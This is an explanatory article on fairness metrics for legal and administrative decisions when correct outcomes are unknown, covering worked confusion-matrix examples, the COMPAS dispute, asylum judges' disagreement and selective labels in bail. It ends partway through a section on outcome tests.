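# Fairness metrics for legal and administrative decisions when the correct outcome is unknown

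## The fairness metrics and the facts each one needs

Fairness metrics are statistics for comparing how a decision procedure treats different groups of people. Most come from machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from past cases to predict new ones. The usual kind is a group-parity metric, which compares a single rate across groups, such as the share of people whom a program wrongly marks as risky. The procedure counts as fair if the rate is the same for every group. The groups tend to be defined by traits that discrimination law already protects, such as race, sex or nationality.

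Courts and public offices make many of the decisions to which researchers apply these metrics. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and, later, what sentence to impose. A ministry grants or refuses asylum, a welfare office chooses which claimants to investigate, and a tax authority chooses which returns to audit. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, lists pretrial detention, immigration detention, child-protection screening and welfare eligibility among the areas where statistical prediction had begun to inform decisions. Some systems used for such decisions have done serious harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, which led to wrongful accusations against low-income and minority families, and Australia's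 "robodebt" scheme, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued people for the money.

An analyst can use the metrics to assess a predictive tool, by comparing its forecasts with what happened later, or to assess decisions made by people such as judges and caseworkers. Amsterdam did both when it tested a program for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the published method of a journalistic investigation, the city computed the same error measure for the program and for its caseworkers.

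To say that a flag or a refusal was wrong, someone has to know the correct outcome of the case, which is called its ground truth. The outcome recorded in the data, which the analyst treats as ground truth, rightly or wrongly, is called its label. In the standard account, which Baumann sets out, the ground truth is unknown when the decision is due, so a program has to learn from earlier cases in which it is known. This works tolerably for loans, which borrowers either repay or don't. But after an asylum refusal, there may be no later event that settles whether the refusal was right.

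### A worked example with 2,000 claimants

Suppose a welfare office pays a benefit to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 200 claimants are ineligible, and in group B, 400 are. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true, so the base rates of ineligibility are 20% and 40%. A tool flags claimants for investigation, and by two measures it works equally well on both groups. In each group, 80% of the people it flags are ineligible (its precision, or positive predictive value, PPV), and it flags 80% of the ineligible people (its recall, or true positive rate). The tool's other rates for each group can be calculated from these figures.

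| | A: ineligible | A: eligible | B: ineligible | B: eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 320 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 80 | 520 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 400 | 600 |

A confusion matrix is a grid that compares decisions with the truth. True positives (TP) are ineligible people whom the tool flags, and false positives (FP) are eligible people whom it flags. False negatives (FN) are ineligible people whom it does not flag, and true negatives (TN) are eligible people whom it does not flag. N is the number of people in the group.

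Demographic parity compares the flag rate, (TP + FP)/N. The tool flags 200 people in A and 400 in B, 20% against 40%, so it fails. Working that out takes no knowledge of who was really ineligible, which is a large practical attraction. Mitchell and colleagues give other reasons for looking at decisions alone: the people affected may prefer one decision whatever the truth about them (nobody wants to be in detention), and the recorded outcomes may be less accurate for one group than for another. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity would condemn a flawless tool. In the example, a tool that flagged exactly the ineligible people would still flag twice as many in B. The metric would also pass an office that chose carefully in one group and drew lots in the other, provided the totals matched. (The "80% rule" of US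 discrimination law sets the same kind of rates against each other as a ratio.)

The false positive share, FP/N, is the share of the whole group that the tool wrongly flags, which is 4% for A and 8% for B. Amsterdam chose this metric, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that the burden should fall evenly across groups.

The false discovery rate, FP/(TP + FP), is calculated only from the people flagged. It is 20% in both A (40 out of 200) and B (80 out of 400). Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is equivalent to equal false discovery rates, so the tool satisfies it.

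The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. It is 5% in A (40 of 800) and 13.3% in B (80 of 600). An eligible claimant in B is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as an eligible claimant in A.

The last three measures have confusingly similar names and the same numerator but different denominators, so the choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. For Amsterdam's first model, Lighthouse Reports found a false positive rate of 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants against 25.9% for Dutch ones, and a false positive share of 17.7% against 13.7%. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.6% against 33.3%, which means that the model's flags were more often wrong for them.

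Hardt and colleagues proposed two conditions. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, TP/(TP + FN), and the tool passes with 80% in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which the tool does not have. Whom each condition protects depends on which outcome is called positive. In their credit example the positive outcome is a repaid loan, so equal opportunity protects borrowers who would repay. In a search for ineligible claimants the positive outcome is ineligibility, so equal opportunity means only that ineligible people in both groups face the same chance of discovery. Eligible claimants are protected by equal false positive rates instead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates because its examples code the unwelcome decision as positive.

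Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same chance of being ineligible in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s, where Y = 1 stands for "ineligible". A stricter version adds that the chance must equal the score, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are ineligible. The example's flag, treated as a score with two values, is not calibrated. In both groups, 80% of flagged people are ineligible, but among people who are not flagged, 5% are ineligible in A (40 out of 800) and 13.3% in B (80 out of 600). These last two percentages match the false positive rates only because the tool happens to flag exactly as many people in each group as are ineligible.

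Calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority, so it scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

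Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and writes the condition as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y). Here d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, measured by how much they differ in respects relevant to the decision. Mx and My are the probabilities of each outcome for the two, and D is the distance between those probabilities. If two claimants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a flag may differ by at most ten percentage points. A confusion matrix can't be used to check this, because it contains no individuals. Checking it requires d, which Dwork and colleagues say "expresses ground truth" or, where none is available, society's best approximation. The metric therefore still needs a correct answer, but about which cases are alike rather than about the outcome of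 each case.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

By construction, the tool is equally precise and equally thorough in both groups, and still its false positive rates come apart. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this. Let p be the base rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of ineligible people whom the tool misses (1 minus recall). As a share of the whole group, the tool's correct flags come to p × (1 − FNR). Every correct flag brings (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones with it; at 80% precision that is one wrong flag for every four right ones. The product of the two is the false positive share. Dividing it by 1 − p, the share of the group that is eligible, gives the false positive rate:

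FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% for group B. When precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, so unequal base rates lead to unequal false positive rates. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

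An office that insists on equal false positive rates must therefore accept a tradeoff. It could lower group B's rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%. The tool could then make only 30 wrong flags in B, and so only 120 correct ones, and it would miss 280 of the 400 ineligible people instead of 80. If the office lowered B's rate to 5% but kept recall at 80%, precision in B would have to rise to 91%, which requires a better tool. Or the office could raise group A's rate to match B's by flagging about 67 more eligible people in A, which would equalize the odds perfectly but help no one.

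Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when groups have different base rates. A group's flag rate equals p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate and FPR is its false positive rate. If two groups have the same recall and FPR but different base rates, their flag rates can match only when recall equals FPR. Such a tool flags eligible and ineligible people at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart. Mitchell and colleagues report the general form of this result. They also report that a calibrated score can satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

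Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for scores. They combine the strict version of calibration with two balance conditions: eligible people (the "positive class" in the paper) should have the same average score in both groups, and so should ineligible people (the "negative class"). All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

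A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group that is ineligible, x the average score of its ineligible members and y that of its eligible members. Under strict calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of ineligible people in it, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too, so the groups have equal base rates. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the tool is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate versions of the three conditions require approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same constraint applies to a panel of judges.

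### The COMPAS dispute

These results either came out of a public dispute about COMPAS or were soon linked to it. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, where it informs pretrial release decisions. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) declared the software biased against black people. ProPublica published the evidence in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores with court records, treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk", and counted the defendants who were arrested again within two years.

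| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those scored higher risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row. Defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Northpointe called the gaps in the error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica answered that this was true but incomplete. The score may look unbiased to a judge, but a black defendant who will not reoffend is about twice as likely as a white one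 to get a higher-risk score.

One sentence in the rejoinder also uses the wrong denominator. It gives 45% as the share of black higher-risk defendants who were misclassified, and 23% as the share of white ones. Those are the shares misclassified among defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants scored higher risk, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants were misclassified, so the rate was higher for white defendants.

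Chouldechova showed that both sides had calculated correctly. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Since precision was nearly equal, the identity implies that the false positive and false negative rates could not both match across the two groups. Cutting the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while holding their precision at the white level of 59%, would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest.

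Corbett-Davies and Goel are harsher, concluding that error rates were a poor test of bias to begin with. Suppose a judge knows every defendant's true risk and detains everyone above a single threshold. If one group has more people above the threshold, or more of them only just above it, its false positive rate will generally differ, even though the judge has applied the same standard to everyone. They prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike. Their argument is a strong objection to treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but it doesn't solve the problem of labels, because a risk estimate inherits the errors in the outcomes used to build it. They acknowledge this problem with arrest data, since police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, and they say there is no easy correction.

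That was the premise the two camps had in common. ProPublica took its two-year window from Northpointe's own guide, and Northpointe had itself used arrests that led to a charge as the measure of reoffending in an earlier validation study. Neither side made its case on any other measure of reoffending. Chouldechova did raise the problem, noting that the outcome of interest is a new offence, that many offenders are never caught, and that the comparisons may mislead if police catch one group more often than the other. (Researchers have since recomputed the COMPAS rates on the assumption that the arrest record contains errors.)

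In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had excluded people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had no new arrest. It kept 998 people with a new arrest whom the same rule should have excluded. Correcting the error lowers the overall two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% and also changes precision. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest. By then, many researchers had used ProPublica's file to test fairness methods.

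### Which outcomes each metric takes

Missing outcomes, like wrong ones, affect only some metrics. Suppose the welfare office investigates only the people its tool flags, and the investigations always reach the right answer. The office then knows that 40 of its 200 flags in group A were wrong. That is enough to calculate the false discovery rate and, since the office also knows the size of the group, the false positive share. But it doesn't know how many of the 800 people it didn't flag are eligible. If all of them are, the false positive rate in A is 40 out of 840, or 4.8%. If none of them is, the rate is 40 out of 40, or 100%. Recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. To narrow these ranges, the office needs information about the unflagged people from outside these investigations, such as a check on a random sample of them.

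Newer metrics have the same requirement. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) list the flag rate, the true and false positive rates and precision among the popular measures, along with the false omission rate, FN/(FN + TN), which is the share of unflagged people whom the tool should have flagged. They object that these measures count decisions, when the effect on people is what matters. They prefer to assign a value to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix and compare the average value across groups. This better reflects how a needless investigation affects someone. But when the harm of a decision depends on whether the person was eligible, calculating even a plain group average requires labels, which the flag rate does not.

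The table below assumes, as the example does, that a flag leads to an inquiry that reveals the truth. In bail cases, outcomes instead exist only for people the judge released, because detained defendants have no chance to reoffend outside. Of the error measures above, only the false omission rate can therefore be computed from the records.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Correct outcomes required |
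|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP)/N | 20% | 40% | None |
| False positive share | FP/N | 4% | 8% | Flagged people only |
| False discovery rate (predictive parity) | FP/(TP + FP) | 20% | 20% | Flagged people only |
| False positive rate | FP/(FP + TN) | 5% | 13.3% | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | TP/(TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80% and 5% | 80% and 13.3% | Everyone |
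| Calibration | Share ineligible at each score (flagged; not flagged) | 80%; 5% | 80%; 13.3% | Everyone |
| Individual fairness | No group rate; D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for each pair of people | – | – | None, but an agreed measure of which cases are alike |

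## What a correct legal decision could mean

In the worked example, the welfare office's investigations always established who was ineligible. Few legal decisions have such a check. Whether one could exist even in principle depends on what "correct" means for a given decision, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of ground truth

The simplest test of a correct decision is a later event. A judge who releases a defendant before trial is partly predicting that the defendant will return to court. The court records whether the defendant appears, so checking this prediction requires no interpretation. As with reoffending, the outcome can be observed only for defendants who were released.

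Undeclared income is a hidden fact. It already exists when the welfare office makes its decision, but the office doesn't know about it. Bank statements, payroll records or a full audit would reveal it, so the main obstacle is the cost of investigating. If two competent investigators with the same papers reach different answers, one of them has made a mistake.

Asylum decisions apply an open legal standard to facts. US law protects people who cannot or will not return home because of persecution, or a "well-founded fear" of it, on account of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Even an adjudicator who knew everything about an applicant's past and about the police in her home town would have to decide how large a risk of arrest makes a fear well-founded, and whether a few nights in a cell amount to persecution. Later events wouldn't settle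 whether the fear was well-founded either, since a refused applicant who goes home and comes to no harm may still have had good reason to be afraid. Only legal argument can answer these questions, and it ends in a ruling by someone with the authority to make one.

Judges have discretion to choose the length of a sentence within a lawful range. If a statute allows two to ten years, one judge can impose four years and another six on the same facts, and neither has made a legal error. Twelve years would be wrong because it exceeds the statutory limit, but nothing identifies a single correct sentence within the range. A four-year sentence can still be unlawful if the judge chose it for a forbidden reason, such as the defendant's race, but this can't be determined from its length alone.

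Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, makes a related distinction between labels, which stand in for facts, and the variable that a model predicts, which often stands in for a value judgement, such as who would make a good employee. A model's accuracy is therefore always a measure of how well it predicts a target that somebody chose. Choosing the target is fairly harmless for undeclared income, but for a well-founded fear it already involves taking a position on what the law means.

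Many decisions mix the four kinds. An asylum judge has to decide whether the applicant's story is true, a hidden fact that often no investigation can establish, and then whether the story meets the standard. In the United States, the judge also has discretion over whether to grant asylum. *Asylum* (2016), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that two judges may lawfully differ on whether credible, persuasive and specific testimony needs corroborating evidence.

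### Whether the law has one answer

Legal philosophers have argued for much of the past century about how many cases have several lawful answers, as sentence lengths do, and how many have only one. Legal indeterminacy is the thesis that legal rules sometimes leave more than one answer open. Its strongest versions came from the American legal realists, who attacked the idea that judges deduce decisions from rules, and later from the critical legal studies movement, which sees law as a political practice whose outcomes follow existing power. Many of these writers also thought judges were quite predictable, which is compatible with indeterminacy because judges may share habits and loyalties that the rules don't dictate. A program's accuracy in forecasting rulings is therefore no evidence that the law required them.

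The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a middle position. He argued that general words have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but the wording alone doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In such borderline cases the judge has to choose, though in most cases the rule is clear and binding. Cox (2023), writing about judges who are unsure which theory of law is right, likewise observes that agreement about outcomes is widespread in ordinary cases.

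Ronald Dworkin argued that even a hard case has a legally right answer, because the law includes the principles that best justify the existing rules and precedents. An ideally wise judge, whom he called Hercules, would find that answer. Much of his dispute with Hart is therefore about what counts as law. A theory that counts more moral principles as law can identify a single correct result in more cases.

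Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, attribute another view to the legal philosopher Patterson, who holds that a legal claim is true if the accepted forms of legal argument support it. Truth then depends on institutional endorsement rather than on an answer that exists outside the institution. If the appeal courts have considered a refusal and upheld it, no deeper fact could make it incorrect.

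Dworkin's view that a right answer exists can be of limited help to someone analyzing a dataset of decisions, because an answer nobody can identify can't be recorded in the data.

Steging and Zbiegień also warn against confusing legal indeterminacy with label indeterminacy, in which a label is unknowable because a human intervention fixed what was recorded. Suppose a tenant has an unanswerable claim against a landlord, and the two settle on the courthouse steps. The law was clear, but the record contains no judgment, and nobody can observe the one the court would have given. The reverse also happens: a supreme court rules on a question that the law left wide open, and the record then holds a perfectly firm label. Dropping the settled cases causes a separate problem, selection bias, because the cases that go to trial aren't a random sample of disputes. (The experiment that Steging and Zbiegień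 ran on human rights judgments concerns labels, not the openness of the law.)

### How far judges disagree

In US immigration courts, the outcome of an asylum claim has depended heavily on which judge heard it. The choice of judge would matter little if the law settled most claims and judges applied it reliably. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed immigration judges' decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. Court administrators distributed cases to even out the workload among a court's judges, without regard to merit, so judges in the same court should receive similar mixes of cases. To make the comparison tighter, the study looked at one nationality at a time and included only judges who had decided at least 50 cases from that nationality.

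| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate of any judge | Highest grant rate of any judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. These comparisons use the extremes of each court, and a typical pair of colleagues had more similar grant rates. But in Miami, half the judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average of 30%.

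GAO instead used 595,795 asylum applications completed between fiscal years 1995 and 2014 to estimate a representative applicant's chance of asylum, holding constant such things as nationality, language, legal representation, dependents and the judge's gender and experience. For the period from May 2007 onward, that chance varied from judge to judge by 47 percentage points if she had applied on her own initiative, and by 57 points if she had raised the claim as a defence against removal. GAO could not control for the merits of the claims, because the courts' case management system doesn't record them. Some of the variation may therefore reflect real differences between the judges' caseloads, particularly between cities.

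Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same city. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes court data, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are rougher than those in *Refugee Roulette* because they combine all nationalities and span years in which the national grant rate changed a lot.

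Canada's figures look similar but need more careful interpretation. Rehaag (2025), in *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates*, reports that 25 members of the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada who each decided more than 30 claims in 2024 accepted every one, while another accepted 3.3%. The board explains in its *Explanatory Note to refugee acceptance rates* (2026) that members receive different mixes of claims, partly because of language and location. A member who hears many claims from democracies that respect the rule of law may therefore accept a smaller share.

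Rehaag had already examined this defence in *Troubling patterns in Canadian refugee adjudication* (2008), and agreed that case assignment affects the rates. Using the newer data, Rehaag calculated the rate each member would have had if every claim had succeeded as often as the average claim from the same country. The member who accepted 3.3% had an expected rate of 70.3%, and a colleague who accepted 9.7% had an expected rate of 72.5%. Nationality can't account for gaps that large. Some other sorting might account for part of them, because the board also sends some claims down a faster track, where members can accept them without a hearing.

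The cleanest design gives the same file to several judges, so differences in their decisions can't come from differences in their cases. Partridge and Eldridge did this for criminal sentencing in a 1974 survey of judges. The standard criticism is that judges may answer a questionnaire differently from how they would rule in court, because they hear no advocates, write no reasons and send nobody to prison. A sentencing council comes closer to real conditions because several judges independently recommend a sentence for an actual offender before they discuss the case.

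Agencies that decide many claims sometimes review the quality of their own work. For the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Quality performance in the Refugee Protection Division 2025*, an outside expert in administrative law assessed 70 cases on 24 indicators and graded performance as below, meeting or exceeding expectations. Good grades on such a scale don't show whether a second member would have reached the same result. Appeals are closer to a second opinion. In 2024 the board's appeal division allowed 30.6% of the claimants' appeals that it decided on the merits, although some of those succeeded on new evidence, and people who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused. According to Rehaag, individual appeal members' rates of allowing appeals ranged from 4.8% to 69.1%, so this check on the first decision also depends on which member hears the appeal.

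### What disagreement implies about error

Grant rates alone can prove that judges disagree, and they put a floor under how often. Suppose two judges have comparable dockets, and one grants 20% of claims and the other 60%. Imagine both deciding the same 100 claims. Even if all of the strict judge's 20 grants are among the generous judge's 60, there remain 40 claims that only the generous judge would grant. The two must therefore differ on at least 40% of cases. They could differ on as many as 80%, if the strict judge's 20 grants all fell among the claims that the generous judge refused. In general, for grant rates g₁ and g₂, the share of cases in dispute, D, satisfies

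|g₁ − g₂| ≤ D ≤ min(g₁ + g₂, 2 − g₁ − g₂).

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, uses limits of this kind to find out what decision records can establish about law without first settling what the law is. If each case has exactly one right answer, one of the two judges is wrong in every disputed case. With 40 disputed cases, at least 40 of the 200 decisions are wrong, an average error rate of at least 20%. The bound doesn't identify which judge is wrong. If the law entitles exactly 20 of the 100 applicants to asylum, the strict judge may have made no errors and the generous one may have been wrong 40% of the time. Both judges may also be wrong in cases where they agree, which would raise the average error rate above 20%.

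Now suppose that some cases have two lawful answers. A dispute over one of these cases involves no error. The average error is lowest when all such cases are among the disputed 40%. The minimum is then (40% − L)/2, where L is the share of cases with two lawful answers.

| Share of cases with two lawful answers | Minimum average error of the two judges |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% |
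| 40% or more | 0% |

So if neither judge makes mistakes, the law must leave at least 40% of these cases open, and if the law is nearly always clear, the judges must make many errors between them. Miami's most extreme pair of judges granted 5% and 88% of Colombian claims. Either their average error rate on these claims was above 40%, or the law had no single answer in 83% of them, or the explanation is some mixture of the two.

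Comparing the most extreme pairs of judges overstates the general problem, so it is better to use a whole court. The conference draft of Fischman's article analyses 2,593 asylum cases that the New York immigration court completed in 2003. All the applicants were Chinese and had first applied on their own initiative. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the rates of favourable decisions were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. Two judges drawn at random would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the cases. If every case had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the cases were open, with no single right answer, at least 10% were wrong. At least 84% of the cases would have to be open for no judge to have erred, far more than the occasional hard case Hart described.

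The calculation depends on the judges having comparable dockets, so the Canadian rates can't simply go into the formula. Small dockets are also a problem, because the grant rates of two judges who apply identical standards will differ by chance.

The minimum disagreement implied by two judges' voting rates can be well below their actual disagreement. Both can be calculated for justices of the US Supreme Court, because they vote on the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, by the coding that Fischman used, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. From these rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

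Equal grant rates show even less, because two judges who each grant half of their cases may agree on all of them or on none. Norris builds a model around this point, in which each judge perceives the strength of a case with some error and grants it if it seems strong enough to meet that judge's threshold. Two judges who have the same threshold but make large errors will have matching grant rates and still disagree often.

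### Why disagreement does not show that there is no truth

Figures like these show that judges disagree, but not that asylum decisions have no correct answer. Doctors can disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, even though the patient either has one or doesn't. The New York figures are compatible with widespread indeterminacy. They are also compatible with Dworkin's view, but if that view is right, at least one decision in five was wrong. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) starts from roughly the position that there is no correct answer, and assesses each decision by comparing it with similar ones. *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, allows that a judge whose grant rate is far from the average may be the one deciding fairly. *Empirical Doctrine* argues that no imaginable empirical method could measure whether legal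 doctrine is determinate.

Agreement among judges does not prove that their decisions are correct. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly increases disagreement while lowering the court's error rate.

Recent American asylum figures show how easily judges can agree without being correct. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted 5.5% of asylum cases in June 2026, against 38.2% in August 2024. Many of the judges are new, and three-quarters of the 130 who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. If two judges each grant 5.5% of the same claims, they can differ on at most 11% of them, so disagreement would be low even if both chose at random. Whether the new rate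 is nearer to the correct one depends on how many applicants have a well-founded fear of persecution, which the grant rate does not measure.

The choice between the two readings affects which reforms make sense. *Refugee Roulette* recommended better training and more effective appellate review, which makes sense if the disparities are mostly errors. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky replied that such reforms would bring only marginal improvements, in part because he thought the law left many cases open. In an open case, it is hard to say why an appeal judge's preference should count for more than the first judge's.

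### What each view means for the metrics

If every case has a right answer, the confusion matrix is well defined, but a single judge's ruling is a poor way to fill it in. Suppose two nationalities have 1,000 applicants each, and 400 in each group are entitled to asylum. The strict judge from the earlier example hears all the cases from one group and grants 200, all deserved. The generous judge hears the other group and grants 600, the 400 deserved claims and 200 others. A tool that grants exactly the right 400 in each group is then tested against the judges' rulings. In the strict judge's group, the tool appears to grant 200 of the 800 claims that should fail, a false positive rate of 25%. In the generous judge's group that rate is zero, but the tool appears to miss a third of the deserving applicants. The tool fails equalized odds only because different judges heard the two groups. Random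 assignment would spread both judges' errors over both nationalities, while assignment by language or region, as in Canada, can concentrate them.

On the view that a legal decision is correct if the institution endorses it, every final ruling is a correct label by definition. Error rates then measure how often a tool departs from the institution's rulings. They can't show that the institution itself treats one nationality worse, because its own rulings are the standard of correctness.

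If some cases have two lawful answers, the matrix needs a third column for cases in which the law requires neither result. False positive and false negative rates have no meaning for these cases, but an office can still discriminate in them. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 cases, the law requires a grant in 300, requires a refusal in 300 and leaves 400 open. An office decides all the clear cases correctly, then grants 300 of the open cases in one group and 100 in the other. Its error rates are zero for both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its overall grant rates are 60% and 40%. To detect discrimination here, an analyst has to compare how the office treats similar people in the open cases. Someone with legal knowledge has to read the files to identify those cases.

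## Outcomes known only for some people: bail decisions

Whether a released defendant missed a hearing is a plain fact, which makes release decisions easier to evaluate than asylum decisions. A detained defendant can't miss court, so the judge's own decision determines which defendants have an outcome to record. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

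Predictive tools have the same problem because they are trained on data about defendants whom judges released in the past. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 report that more than 60% of Americans lived in places that used such tools for pretrial decisions.

### What the court's records leave open

Suppose judges in one court release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 commit pretrial misconduct, meaning that they offend or miss court. The misconduct rate is 20%, but only among people the judges thought were safe to release. If the judges have any skill, the 300 people they detained are riskier on average, though we can't tell from the records by how much.

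They do set limits. If none of the 300 would have committed misconduct, the rate for all 1,000 defendants is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. If all of them would have, it is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. For a release rate r and a misconduct rate m among the people released, the average risk μ of the whole group satisfies

rm ≤ μ ≤ rm + (1 − r).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of people detained. Adding more defendants with the same rates would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the unknown outcomes of detained people rather than from a small sample.

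The error rates are even less certain when detention is treated as the flag. Of the 700 people released, 560 behaved, so between 560 and 860 of the 1,000 defendants would have behaved if released. The judges' false positive rate, the share of this group whom they detained, is therefore between 0% and 35%. Their recall, the share of would-be offenders and absentees whom they detained, is between 0% and 68%.

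If an analysis includes only people whose outcomes are known, decisions will always appear fair on some metrics. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that among people who got a loan, the creditworthy ones in every group had a 100% approval rate, so a test of equal opportunity finds no disparity however the lender behaved.

Other metrics can show a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 of them in each group would commit misconduct if released, so its precision is 50% for both. In group A, the judge knows something useful that isn't in the data, and detains 40 of the 50 risky people and 10 of the harmless ones. In group B, the judge is guessing and detains 25 of each. An analyst who looks at the 50 flagged people released in each group will find 10 cases of misconduct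 in A and 25 in B. The tool's precision then appears to be 20% in A and 50% in B, only because the judge was better at identifying the risky people in A.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn against evaluating tools in this way. They instead assume that, apart from chance, the recorded facts about a case explain who got released. A released defendant can then stand in for a detained one with the same age, charge and record. This assumption is reasonable if a computer made the earlier decisions from those facts alone, but it fails for the judge in the example, who knew something about the defendants in group A that the data don't contain.

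### Outcome tests and the people at the margin

The outcome test, a popular test of discrimination, seems to avoid the problem of missing outcomes because it compares groups only on how decisions turned out for the people selected. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, trace it to the economist Gary Becker. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank was presumably approving only exceptionally good Black applicants. If police find contraband less often when they search Black drivers than when they search white drivers, they are probably searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion. In bail, a lower misconduct rate among released Black defendants would suggest that judges held them to a stricter standard for release.

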